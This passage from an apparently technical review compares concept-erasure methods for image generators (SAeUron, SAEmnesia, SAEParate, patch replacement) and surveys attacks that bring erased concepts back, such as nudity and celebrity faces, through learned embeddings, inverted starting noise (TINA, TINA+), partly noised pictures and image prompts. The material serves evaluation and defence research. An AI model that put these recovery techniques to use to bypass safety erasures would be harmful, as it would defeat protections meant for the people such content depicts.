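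The loss rewards activity when the concept is present but doesn't directly penalise activity when it is absent. The labels are also crude, since they come from the prompt and apply to every position, so a patch of sky behind a bear is labelled "bear". In the sample maps, though, the trained features covered the object more completely, and more consistently across denoising steps, than the best feature from SAeUron's SAE.

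The training concentrated the concepts. The highest feature score for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Across the 20 objects, the single feature assigned to an object identified it almost as well as all the features together at most denoising steps.

This shortens the search for settings. Cassano and colleagues count 210 evaluations per object for SAeUron, which combines seven multipliers with 30 possible numbers of features. SAEmnesia needs only seven evaluations, one for each multiplier, but each of its training steps takes 385 milliseconds instead of 71.

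One feature per concept also makes it easier to erase several objects together, though doing so still damages what the model is meant to keep. After erasing nine objects, SAEmnesia had a removal rate of 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. Its average accuracy on everything it was meant to keep was 60.9%, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron.

SAEmnesia's design depends on a known list of concepts. When Cassano and colleagues trained it on half the styles, it removed 53.1% of the held-out styles, barely more than SAeUron's 50.7%. They expect stable assignments of concepts to features to become difficult once the vocabulary reaches 20,000 concepts.

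### Pushing concepts apart

SAEParate, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, targets overlap. It lets a concept use several features but trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of activity. For each training picture, the developer averages the feature strengths over all positions, giving more weight to those where cross-attention links the image to the concept's words. This reduces the influence of the sky behind the bear. After scaling the average to length one, giving $u_i$, the developer adds a contrastive loss:

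$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSC}} = \text{mean}_{i,j}\Big[\log\Big(\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}}\Big) - s_{ij}\Big], \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{0.07}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the patterns of pictures $i$ and $j$, divided by a constant. The mean is over pairs $i,j$ with the same label, and $k$ runs over all the other pictures in the batch. The loss falls when pictures with the same label have similar patterns and pictures with different labels do not.

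For example, if three features have strengths (3, 1, 0) for cats and (3, 0, 1) for dogs, the cosine similarity between the two patterns is 0.9 because the first feature is strong in both. Training can lower the loss by representing cats and dogs with separate features.

Kim and colleagues also give the encoder an extra nonlinear layer. In a test using an eighth of the training data, the contrastive loss alone raised object removal from 58.1% to 83.8%. The extra layer alone lowered it to 47.6%, but using both raised it to 95.6%. The ordinary encoder apparently isn't flexible enough to separate concepts as far as the loss requires.

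The chosen features for different objects no longer overlapped in the subset that Kim and colleagues plotted, and overlapped much less across all 20 objects. But separating the features raised the variance that the SAE left unexplained from 17.2% to 21.7% in a matched comparison. Kim and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because the pictures fitted their captions about as well as before. For someone who needs the concept to stay absent, however, it means that suppression can't reach as much of each activation.

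The table gives each team's results for erasing objects on UnlearnCanvas, in per cent.

| Tested by | Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassano and colleagues | SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| Cassano and colleagues | SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | SAeUron | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 |

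Both methods improve on SAeUron, but the sizes of their gains aren't comparable because the two sets of figures for SAeUron differ so much. SAEmnesia's average over the three measures is nine points above SAeUron's in the first pair of rows, but it would be less than two points above SAeUron's average in the second pair.

The settings probably account for some of this. In the SAEmnesia comparison, SAeUron's multipliers averaged −21.25. They included −15 for jellyfish and −20 for towers, whereas Cywiński and Deja had used −1 for both.

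SAEParate handles unfamiliar concepts better than SAEmnesia. With an SAE trained on half the styles, it removed 72.6% of the others, while SAeUron removed 51.0%. When Kim and colleagues erased five objects in sequence, SAeUron's accuracy on the remaining concepts fell to 5%, while SAEParate's stayed at 88%. But SAEParate removed the last two objects only 67% and 73% of the time.

### The artefact objection

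*Look But Don't Touch* (Cassano et al., June 2026) argues that SAE features detect concepts well but control them poorly. Three of the five authors had also worked on SAEmnesia, so the criticism applies to their own method.

The later blocks of a generator learned to process activations within a certain range. Giving a feature a large negative strength can push activations far outside that range, and the later blocks may then produce an incoherent image. Cassano and colleagues measured this shift by generating one image per object and comparing activations with and without suppression at positions where the SAE had detected the object. At the median multiplier they considered, about 28% of the individual values fell outside the original distribution for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. The lengths of the activation vectors, normally around 100, reached 1,000.

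The damage appears as grey or white blobs, ghostly silhouettes and nearly blank pictures. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, detected such artefacts in 2% of the unedited model's images, 57% of SAEuron's and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's. Eighteen people judged a smaller set of 150 images. By majority vote, they found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and in none of the unedited model's.

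UnlearnCanvas's removal score doesn't reflect these artefacts, because a horse counts as removed whether the image shows an empty field or a grey blob.

### Replacing patches

Cassano and colleagues propose using the features only to locate the object. Their method, patch embedding replacement, marks every position where a chosen feature exceeds its average strength, along with the neighbouring positions. It then overwrites each marked activation with one picked at random from the unmarked positions in the same picture:

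$$x'_p = \begin{cases} x_q & \text{if } p \text{ is marked, with } q \text{ a random unmarked position}\\ x_p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The generator produced every replacement activation, for the same picture and denoising step. There is no multiplier to tune. At marked positions, replacement discards the whole activation, including the remainder that the SAE cannot reconstruct.

Cassano and colleagues applied this to the SAEs from SAeUron and SAEmnesia and to a guided SAE (G-SAE), a supervised design they adapted from language models. Each cell gives the percentage with scaling, then with replacement.

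| SAE | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 / 85.4 | 85.6 / 81.1 | 74.1 / 86.6 | 57.0 / 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 / 91.4 | 91.4 / 91.9 | 88.5 / 98.0 | 49.8 / 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 / 94.0 | 96.1 / 96.1 | 95.6 / 95.9 | 43.1 / 22.5 |

Replacement greatly reduces artefacts with every SAE. It makes removal slightly less effective with two of them and much more effective with the third. In 1,183 judgements, people compared an image from SAEmnesia with replacement to one without it. They preferred the image with replacement in 885 judgements and the one without in 42, and rated both images bad in 231.

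Cassano and colleagues also tested how well the features cover an object by replacing only the positions where a chosen feature was active, without the neighbours. Removal fell to 49% with SAeUron's SAE and 78% with SAEmnesia's, but stayed at 93% with G-SAE's. Some information about an object spreads into neighbouring positions, so missed patches may not explain all of the drop. Still, the results suggest that SAeUron's features leave much of the object unmarked, and that supervision helps.

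It also casts doubt on SAeUron's removal rate. Scaling and replacement without the neighbours act at the same positions, yet scaling removes 87% of objects and replacement removes 49%. Much of SAeUron's effect on objects may therefore come from extreme activations disrupting the picture rather than from removing what those positions encode.

The gains from replacement also depend on detection. Replacement cut SAeUron's artefact rate from 98% to 4% for birds but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and the rate for humans stayed at 31%.

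### How far the objection reaches

The strength of the multipliers complicates the comparison. The multipliers considered for SAeUron and SAEmnesia ran from −1 to −30, with a median of −15. SAEmnesia's chosen multiplier was −5 for 13 of the 20 objects, so the activation measurements probably overstate the shift in normal use. SAeUron's scores in *Look But Don't Touch* match those in *SAEmnesia*, so SAeUron presumably ran with the same multipliers in both papers, some of them far stronger than its developers had used.

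*Look But Don't Touch* also omits the reconstruction error from its formula for SAeUron, whereas Cywiński and Deja add it back. If the experiments omitted it too, losing it caused part of the change, but that loss can't easily explain vectors ten times their usual length. For G-SAE, Cassano and colleagues added a vector to the original activation, which keeps the error. Even so, 99.5% of the resulting vectors had lengths outside the usual distribution.

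The objection still partly applies to methods that scale features. For the sample pictures in *SAEmnesia*, Cassano and colleagues used a multiplier of −1 and suppressed features only in the last 25 denoising steps to reduce artefacts, but their benchmark results come from suppressing features at every step.

Kim and colleagues treat artefacts as a separate problem from overlap. The same multiplier can have very different effects in different SAEs, because SAeUron's rule also multiplies by the feature's average strength on pictures of the concept. SAEParate's small multipliers, between −0.1 and −1 for 18 of the 20 objects, therefore don't establish that it avoids artefacts. Kim and colleagues report neither how far their activations move nor how often artefacts appear. SAEParate's FID of 64.0 is close to SAeUron's 62.2, which is weak evidence that it avoids SAeUron's artefacts.

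The objection is therefore well supported for SAeUron and SAEmnesia at settings strong enough to erase objects, but it remains open for SAEParate. Counting artefacts in SAEParate's erased images, preferably with human raters, would help settle it.

### Styles, breeds and nudity

Single styles come closest to having one feature per concept. Using one feature per style, SAEParate removed 99.6% of the targets and kept 99.2% of the other styles. SAEmnesia removed 96.6% and kept 98.7%, about the same as SAeUron. Patch replacement suits styles less well in principle, because a style usually covers the whole picture and leaves few clean patches to copy. If the features mark every position, the method uses random noise instead. Cassano and colleagues tested it on objects and nudity, but not on styles.

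Some objects are hard to distinguish from the style around them. Cassano and colleagues mention flames and jellyfish as difficult cases for SAEmnesia, and SAEParate used its strongest object multipliers, −5 and −10, for the same two.

Erasing a combination of concepts is more demanding than erasing a single concept. To erase dogs in a cartoon style, for example, a method has to keep both realistic dogs and cartoon flowers. Kim and colleagues tested 50 such pairs of a style and an object. Style consistency measures how well a method preserves pictures that share only the target's style, and object consistency measures how well it preserves pictures that share only the target's object.

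| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% |

SAEmnesia's low object consistency suggests that giving a combination its own feature doesn't stop that feature from responding to the object in other styles. SAEmnesia was not designed for this task, and Kim and colleagues adapted it by treating each combination as a separate concept. SAEParate had an advantage because it was trained for the test. Its loss gave four times the weight to pictures that matched on only one attribute, and at least a fifth of every training batch came from the 50 target combinations.

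Similar concepts are hard to separate even with supervision. Cassano and colleagues counted the denoising steps at which cats and dogs shared their most active feature. There were 10 in SAeUron and 10 in the version of SAEmnesia that gave the main results. A version trained from scratch had only 3 and performed almost as well overall. Two versions with a different loss had none, but they kept at most 58% of styles. SAEmnesia's correlation penalty separates objects from styles, but it does not directly separate one object from another, such as cats from dogs.

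Dog breeds are an even finer test. ConceptPrune partly failed it, because related breeds disappeared along with the English Springer. Kim and colleagues tried to erase Golden Retrievers while keeping 13 other breeds, giving SAEParate only two labels, one for Golden Retrievers and one for all the others. SAEParate removed the Golden Retriever in every test image and kept the other breeds 77.2% of the time. SAeUron removed the Golden Retriever 75.0% of the time and kept the other breeds 33.1% of the time. Two labels can evidently be enough for a fairly specific erasure, although SAEParate still failed to keep the other breeds in nearly a quarter of their images.

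One feature does not seem to be enough for nudity, which has no single look. On the I2P prompts, the detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images. SAeUron reduced this to 18 by suppressing 205 features. SAEmnesia left 47 with one feature and 9 with two, but the two-feature version used a multiplier of −600. SAEmnesia used two features because the SAE's training included only two prompts about nudity, "naked man" and "naked woman". The two features might therefore represent those phrases better than they represent nudity in general.

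These counts may be low partly because the images were ruined. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues found artefacts in 98% of SAEmnesia's images from the nudity test. Patch replacement cut this to 39.7%, and with one feature it also lowered the number of exposed body parts from 47 to 27. FID and CLIP similarity had not revealed the problem because they were measured on ordinary captions, where suppression is weaker.

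Kim and colleagues treated "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate targets. On sexual prompts from I2P, targeting "naked woman" with SAEParate reduced detections of exposed female breasts and genitalia from 340 to 89, without reducing the few male detections. Targeting "naked man" reduced male detections from 14 to none, but also reduced female detections from 340 to 266. SAEParate's features for the two concepts are much more separate than those of SAeUron, which left 253 female detections when the target was "naked woman". SAEParate still left about a quarter of the female detections, so separating a concept from its neighbours does not guarantee that all of it is removed.

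### Only prompts as inputs

The three papers test recovery with prompts optimised by UnlearnDiffAtk or Ring-A-Bell, and Kim and colleagues add reworded prompts. None tests a learned embedding, an inverted image or an image prompt. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, object removal fell from 83.7% to 34.2% for SAeUron (49.5 points), from 97.6% to 57.5% for SAEmnesia (40.1) and from 94.9% to 49.7% for SAEParate (45.2). Cleaner features therefore raised removal before the attack but only slightly reduced how much the attack recovered. Patch replacement increased the drop to 56.3 points with SAeUron's SAE and reduced it to 34.9 with SAEmnesia's.

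In newer generators, a concept may be able to bypass the SAE. Kim and colleagues tested SAEParate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, a transformer that updates word vectors and image vectors together. They suppressed features only in the image vectors, and warn that the word vectors might then carry the concept back into the image. On this model, SAEParate removed 71.7% of target objects, compared with 43.3% for SAeUron, but kept 60.3% of other objects, compared with 70.8%.

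Supervision also ties the features more closely to prompts. SAEmnesia takes its labels from their wording, and SAEParate's training gives more weight to positions that attend to the concept's name. Neither method needs the prompt's words after training, but a feature trained on horses generated from prompts may not respond to a horse from an inverted photograph. A simple test is to check whether the patches marked by the patch-replacement masks cover the horse.

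## Recovering a concept through starting noise and reference images

Tests that use only prompts leave out much of what people do with image generators. For example, when someone edits a photograph of a horse, the photograph can supply the concept to a model from which horses have supposedly been erased, even if the prompt doesn't mention a horse.

If a horse then appears in the output, the model may still be able to draw horses, or the input may have contained so much of the horse that almost any network would have reproduced it. A learned embedding contains little of the picture, while an inverted latent contains nearly all of it, so the same success rate is weaker evidence that the model can still draw horses when the input is an inverted latent.

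### Learned embeddings

Of these inputs, a learned embedding is the most like a prompt, because it replaces a word and enters through cross-attention. It is a single vector, so it can convey what kind of horse is in a picture but not where the horse's outline is. If the model generates a horse from it, most of the horse's shape must come from the model's weights.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* introduced this test in 2023. Weng and colleagues repeated it in December 2025 for M-ErasureBench, which compares several inputs on models erased with ESD, UCE and Receler. The tester learns each embedding from one reference picture, using either the erased model, which requires access to its weights, or the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector found the erased class.

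| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Embedding from the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, from slightly altered pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Embedding from the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

ESD and UCE offered almost no protection against an attacker with access to the weights. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, held up better, but its protection varied widely between concepts. The detector found dogs in 92% of Receler's images and horses in 23%.

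In the third row, adding random noise to the reference pictures made the embeddings more effective, which seems odd. Weng and colleagues suggest that the noise shifts the meaning of the learned vector. That shift would help if ESD and UCE mainly act on embeddings near the concept's usual name, since a vector further away would avoid the edit and still evoke the concept.

A low score on this test is harder to interpret than a high one. On an ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased, Xiang and colleagues recovered the style with learned embeddings in only 8% of images. The rate was low because, as their sample pictures show, the embedding mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself. Since the embedding represented the man rather than his style, the result is weak evidence about whether the model could still generate images in that style.

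### Inverted starting noise

An inverted latent has as many numbers as the latent of the finished picture. Together with the network that produced it, this latent determines the whole picture, including details such as the position of an animal's hooves. If the prompt is empty, text has no influence on the result.

Weng and colleagues took pictures that the original model had generated and inverted them with either the erased model or the original. They then gave the resulting latent and one of four prompts to the erased model to generate a new image. In each cell below, the first number is for inversion with the erased model and the second is for inversion with the original.

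| Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9 / 57.3 | 94.9 / 95.2 | 94.4 / 79.0 |
| "image" | 70.7 / 40.7 | 74.7 / 58.9 | 77.3 / 44.8 |
| "object" | 55.7 / 53.1 | 47.9 / 36.9 | 56.9 / 54.4 |
| The concept's name | 57.5 / 39.5 | 91.2 / 34.7 | 59.7 / 28.0 |

The erased class reappeared in over 90% of images for all three methods when the prompt was empty and the attacker had access to the weights. Receler's adversarial training had kept the rate at 15% for both plain and adversarial prompts, but it made no difference in this setting.

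With an empty prompt, the choice of model for the inversion made little difference for UCE, as expected, because UCE leaves the text-free prediction almost unchanged. ESD and Receler changed that prediction more, so latents from the original model suited them less well. Inverting on the erased model removes this advantage for ESD and Receler, because the latent then fits the edited model.

Any non-empty prompt lowered the rate, even the word "image", which is unrelated to the erased classes. The likely reason is guidance, which has no effect with an empty prompt but with any word pushes the latent off the path that the inversion traced. A lower rate with the concept's name is therefore weak evidence that the erasure is working. For ESD and Receler with inversion on the erased model, the concept's name lowered the rate no more than the word "object" did.

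Latents can also come from a slightly different generator. When Weng and colleagues inverted the pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated with erased versions of 1.4, the recovery rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. They attribute the high rates to latents that fall outside the regions where training taught the model to suppress the concept. That may explain why the rates for ESD and Receler were higher than with latents from version 1.4, but UCE's rate fell from 95.2%.

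M-ErasureBench has no comparison with a model that never learned the concept, so it is unclear how much of the 90% comes from the weights and how much from the latent.

### IRECE

Weng and colleagues propose a defence, IRECE, that removes the concept from the latent itself. At one early denoising step, IRECE adds up the cross-attention maps for the concept's name, which indicate where in the picture the model associates the latent with that word. Positions above a threshold form a mask $M$, and IRECE replaces the latent there with fresh noise $\xi$:

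$$z_t^* = (1-M)\odot z_t + M\odot \xi$$

Generation then continues as usual. Making the replacement too early disrupts the layout of the whole picture, while making it too late leaves too few steps to blend in the new content. A low threshold also removes neighbouring objects, and a high one leaves traces of the target.

In the hardest setting, with an empty prompt and inversion on the erased model, IRECE reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. The effect depends heavily on the object. With UCE, the rate fell from 95% to 27% for trucks, but only from 98% to 82% for automobiles.

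In IRECE, the erased models usually didn't draw the object again once fresh noise had replaced the part of the latent that held it, so much of the earlier success must have depended on information in that part. This doesn't show that the models had lost the ability to draw the object, because an unedited model with an empty prompt would also be unlikely to draw a truck there. Running IRECE on the unedited model would show how much the erasure contributes to the object's absence.

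Like SAeUron's autoencoder, IRECE is a separate module, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

### TINA: inversion without text

Ordinary inversion relies on an approximation whose errors add up when the prompt is empty. *TINA* (Xiang and colleagues, March 2026) replaces that approximation with a search, at each noise level, for a latent that satisfies the exact DDIM formula. The tester uses the erased model and pictures of the concept that the unedited model generated, but no text. A classifier then checks whether the concept appears in the regenerated picture.

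The extra accuracy matters for recovery. On an ESD model with tench, a kind of fish, erased, ordinary text-guided inversion recovered the fish in 30% of cases and TINA recovered it in 70%. EasyInv, an inversion method developed for editing photographs, recovered it without text in 24% to 34% of cases across five erasure methods.

Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods, each on the kinds of concept it was designed to erase. On a Scissorhands model, TINA recovered tench in 78% of cases, compared with 6% for the best prompt attack and 0% for learned embeddings. On a SalUn model, it recovered nudity in 71% of cases, compared with 15% for the best prompt attack. TINA's lowest rate was 44%, for Van Gogh's style after erasure with STEREO. When it failed on that style, the regenerated pictures kept the target's composition but lost the brushwork.

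TINA recovered tench in 72% of cases after SalUn had erased it. This seems to fit Wu and Harandi's objection to SalUn's random labels, but their own method, Scissorhands, was no more resistant. Xiang and colleagues called TINA's success proof that existing erasure methods only hide visual knowledge.

### The untrained network

Five months later, the same team found a serious flaw in that argument. For *TINA+* (August 2026), Xiang and colleagues ran the test on a U-Net with random weights, which has not been trained on any images and so contains no information about Van Gogh's style. TINA still "recovered" the style in 60% of 50 cases and the face of the singer Taylor Swift in 88%. The rates for ordinary inversion were 48% and 86%.

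So an untrained network scored higher on Van Gogh's style than a STEREO model, and only 10 to 20 points lower than models treated with the other seven methods in that test. The earlier success rates alone don't show that a model has kept any of the erased concept.

It is easiest to see how this can happen with a network that predicts zero noise everywhere. Each inversion step then only shrinks the latent, and the steps together give

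$$z_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\, z_0$$

The supposed starting noise is a faint copy of the picture. Generation scales it back up by the same factor and returns the original exactly, so this network would pass the test for any picture. A real untrained U-Net doesn't predict exactly zero, but when Xiang and colleagues traced latents through one, the latents weakened in the same way.

The difficulty extends beyond this example. With very small steps, DDIM follows a continuous path, and under mild conditions on the network, exactly one starting latent leads to each picture. This is also true of edited networks, so a starting latent for a picture of a church exists however thorough the erasure was, and finding it proves little. It matters more whether that latent resembles the random noise from which people normally generate or is an extreme case that chance would never produce.

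### Correcting the test

TINA+ uses a property of high-dimensional noise to screen out the worst cases. A latent at noise level $t$ should have a predictable total size, which Xiang and colleagues call its energy, $\|z_t\|^2$. If one mixes the picture $z_0$ with noise in the usual way, the expected energy $m_t$ and its variance $v_t$ are

$$m_t = \alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\alpha_t)D, \qquad v_t = 2(1-\alpha_t)^2 D + 4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2$$

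where $D$ is the number of entries in the latent. The energy score measures how far a latent is from the expected value, in standard deviations:

$$r_t = \frac{\|z_t\|^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, $D$ is 16,384, so the energy of pure noise has a mean of 16,384 and a standard deviation of about 181. The faint copy in the zero-noise example has almost no energy, which is about 90 standard deviations below the mean.

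While searching for the starting latent, TINA+ penalises any latent whose score falls below −10:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}} = \max(0,\; -r_t - 10)^2$$

It also starts from a lightly noised copy of the target instead of the clean picture, because the score function is unstable at very low noise. This change alone reduced the untrained network's scores to 28% for Van Gogh and 60% for Taylor Swift. Adding the energy penalty reduced both to zero.

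Xiang and colleagues then repeated the tests on the twelve erasure methods. The table shows some of the success rates in per cent. "Best prompt" is the most successful prompt attack on the same model.

| Concept | Model | Best prompt | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Untrained | – | 60 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 32 | 70 | 60 |
| Van Gogh | STEREO | 0 | 44 | 46 |
| Tench | ESD | 46 | 70 | 64 |
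| Tench | SalUn | 18 | 72 | 72 |
| Tench | Scissorhands | 6 | 78 | 80 |
| Tench | STEREO | 2 | 72 | 66 |
| Nudity | UCE | 79 | 82 | 97 |
| Nudity | SalUn | 15 | 71 | 74 |
| Nudity | STEREO | 25 | 81 | 97 |

The correction eliminated the untrained network's successes and left most of the other results roughly unchanged. This is the best evidence that erased models differ from models that never learned the concept, because erased models, unlike the untrained network, can regenerate the target from latents of roughly the right size.

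The higher rates for nudity need some caution, since a stricter test shouldn't make recovery easier. The percentages are consistent with 118 target pictures in *TINA+* and 142 in *TINA*, so the rates in the two columns were probably measured on different sets of pictures.

After STEREO had erased three celebrities, all the prompt attacks failed, but TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After ESD had erased parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

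### What the corrected scores measure

An untrained network is an extreme comparison. A well-trained generator whose training data excluded the concept would be more relevant, but Xiang and colleagues don't test one. Such a generator might regenerate images of the concept well, because a network that has learned about edges, textures and lighting, and in the case of a tench, about other fish, can often regenerate pictures it was never trained on.

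The scores for churches add to this doubt. The success of prompt attacks varies widely across the eight methods in that test. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 4% of cases against Scissorhands and 98% against Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses the model's attention to the concept. Under TINA+, seven of the eight methods scored between 90% and 94%. Perhaps all seven leave the knowledge of churches equally intact, or perhaps the test mostly measures a general ability to reconstruct pictures, which none of them was designed to remove. Inverting pictures of other buildings on the same models could show which. If an erased model regenerated castles far more faithfully than churches, the erasure would have removed something specific to churches.

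The energy limit is also loose. Near pure noise, it would accept a latent nine standard deviations below the expected energy, which random sampling would practically never produce. Because energy is a single number, a latent can also have the expected energy and still contain a hidden copy of the picture. Xiang and colleagues describe the criterion as weak and meant to rule out gross failures.

They also offer evidence from inside the network. Starting latents for churches, tench, parachutes and garbage trucks looked alike when plotted, but the activations they caused in the middle of ESD models formed a separate group for each object, so ESD models still process the four objects differently. However, the activations would also form groups if the latents contained the pictures in scrambled form and the network only unscrambled them.

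TINA+ therefore makes it very likely that the tested erasures leave most of the image-forming machinery in place. It is weaker evidence that this machinery still includes knowledge of the erased concept, because the latent already specifies the picture and the model may need only a general ability to redraw it. Learned embeddings are better evidence of such knowledge when they recover the concept, because they carry much less information about the picture than the latent does.

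Lu and colleagues note that Matan Rusanovsky and colleagues had already searched in 2024 for latents that reconstruct erased concepts. The main contribution of *TINA+* is the untrained control, which any later test of this kind should include.

### Partly noised pictures and missing regions

A tester can start the model from a partly denoised picture instead of a latent that looks like noise. Lu and colleagues had the unedited model perform the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model complete the rest. After 5 steps the latent is still mostly noise, but the layout of the picture is beginning to settle. In a separate test, they gave the erased model a picture of the concept with a region missing and had it fill the gap. They then used a classifier to judge the finished picture.

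| Model | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Missing region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 |

A tenth of the steps raised UCE's rate from 4.4% with plain prompts to 42.7%. After 10 steps, the UCE model drew the concept almost as often as the unedited model. UCE's edit evidently protects the start of generation but does little once the object has begun to form. STEREO resisted well after 5 steps but much less well after 10, so even its strong results depend on how much of the picture the tester supplies.

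After ten steps, the concept appeared in 36.9% of images for ESD-u and 54.8% for ESD-x, which tunes only the cross-attention layers. This is encouraging for methods that act beyond cross-attention, although ESD-u had no such clear advantage when Lu and colleagues added noise during generation. Changing the image-processing layers may help more when the latent already contains a recognisable object. But a prompt can still steer the remaining steps, so the latent may not explain the whole gap.

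Gradient ascent and Task Vector did best on this test. An erasure can pass because the test, unlike TINA+, doesn't adapt the starting latent to the edited model. However, these methods also damage unrelated concepts, which counts against them.

The missing-region scores are much less informative, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the tester supplied. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% even though Lu and colleagues found that it filled in little or nothing meaningful. CLIP similarity inside the missing region is more informative. It was about 29 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO.

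Task Vector had resisted learned embeddings almost completely, yet it filled a gap in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably, scoring 25.9 on CLIP similarity. A model could do this by reproducing a memorised painting or by continuing the brushstrokes at the edge of the gap. Repeating the test with less famous paintings would help to distinguish the two.

### Image prompts

*IP-Adapter* (2023) introduced the separate cross-attention layers through which many systems take in image prompts. These layers work from an image encoder's summary of the reference picture. *StoryMaker* (2024) gives the combined output as

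$$Z_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_t, V_t) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_i, V_i)$$

The keys and values $K_t, V_t$ come from the text and $K_i, V_i$ from the image prompt, whose strength is set by $\gamma$. Both terms use the same queries $Q$. Training the adapter changes only the matrices that produce $K_i$ and $V_i$.

*Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) notes that the adapter leaves the base U-Net unchanged, so it works alongside other add-ons. An adapter trained on the original Stable Diffusion should therefore also work with an erased copy that has the same architecture. UCE would not directly affect the image term, but ESD-x would affect it somewhat, because fine-tuning cross-attention can also change the queries.

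The reference picture's summary conveys what the picture shows and some of its style, but much less about its layout than an inverted latent does. If an erased model drew a church from an image prompt, the church's details would have to come largely from trained weights. But some of those weights belong to the adapter, and nobody has erased churches from it. A fair test would therefore need an adapter trained without pictures of churches, or at least an estimate of how much the adapter contributes.

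### What to expect from pruning and sparse features

The three methods tested in M-ErasureBench and the twelve in *TINA* and *TINA+* do not include ConceptPrune or any SAE-based method. Literature searches in 2026 found no other test of pruning or SAE-based erasure that used an inverted latent or an image prompt. Chavhan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues let an attacker use the pruned weights, but only to find better prompts. Of the methods in the TINA tests, Scissorhands and SalUn are the most similar to pruning because they also select important weights, but both then retrain the model.

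Predictions about ConceptPrune and SAeUron are therefore inferences from how the methods work. For ConceptPrune, it is fairly safe to predict that recovery will probably be frequent if the tester inverts the picture on the pruned model. The inversion runs on the network with its zeroed weights, so it finds a latent that works with them. The uniform action of pruning doesn't prevent this, because the tester picks a latent whose activations lead the pruned network to generate the church. A high recovery rate would be weak evidence about whether the pruned weights had held the concept.

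A latent from the original model that already contains a church would test ConceptPrune better. The pruned weights can then block the church only if they matter when the prompt doesn't mention one. Because ConceptPrune selects these weights mostly from early steps, some may only relay the words of the prompt. With an empty prompt, removing those weights would barely affect the church in the latent.

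A partly noised picture could be even harder for ConceptPrune to handle. The pruned weights stay at zero at every step, but ConceptPrune chooses them without checking which weights matter in later steps. This may not matter when the concept comes from a prompt, because if no church forms early, later steps have none to refine. But if the church has already formed in the starting latent, the unpruned weights may be enough to finish it.

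General damage could make pruning look better at erasing concepts than it is. Yang and colleagues suspect that pruning without regard to the concept makes neurons less sensitive across the network. Such a network may reconstruct inverted pictures poorly, whatever they show. A test should therefore include pictures without the erased concept. If a model pruned to erase churches regenerated castles just as badly, the pruning would have damaged its general ability rather than removed churches in particular.

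ConceptPrune may work better against image prompts than against the other inputs. The adapter's output joins the network at the same point as the text's, just before the feed-forward layer that ConceptPrune prunes. Because the U-Net stays frozen while the adapter is trained, training favours signals that the later layers can already use, and these may resemble the signals that words produce. If so, a weight that relays "Van Gogh" from the prompt might also relay his style from a reference picture. The weakness in how ConceptPrune selects weights that would let an inverted painting through could therefore help against an image prompt.

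SAeUron seems better able to resist partly noised pictures because it selects features separately for every step. Late in generation, a half-finished church should produce much the same activations whether it came from a prompt or a photograph. Its resistance is more doubtful at early steps, because the prompted pictures used for selection contained little recognisable content then, whereas an inverted photograph may contain a church from the start. The SAE also learned only from prompted predictions, and skip connections can carry details of the photograph past the SAE's block.

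The way SAeUron suppresses features could also make a failed recovery misleading. A feature just below its threshold passes unchanged, while one just above it changes sign, so a tiny change in the latent near the threshold can cause a large jump in the prediction. Both the argument that every picture has a starting latent and, in effect, the search for that latent depend on predictions varying smoothly. TINA+ might therefore fail on SAeUron because its search breaks down, even if a latent from the original model would bring the church back. A tester would need to try both the TINA+ search and a latent from the original model.

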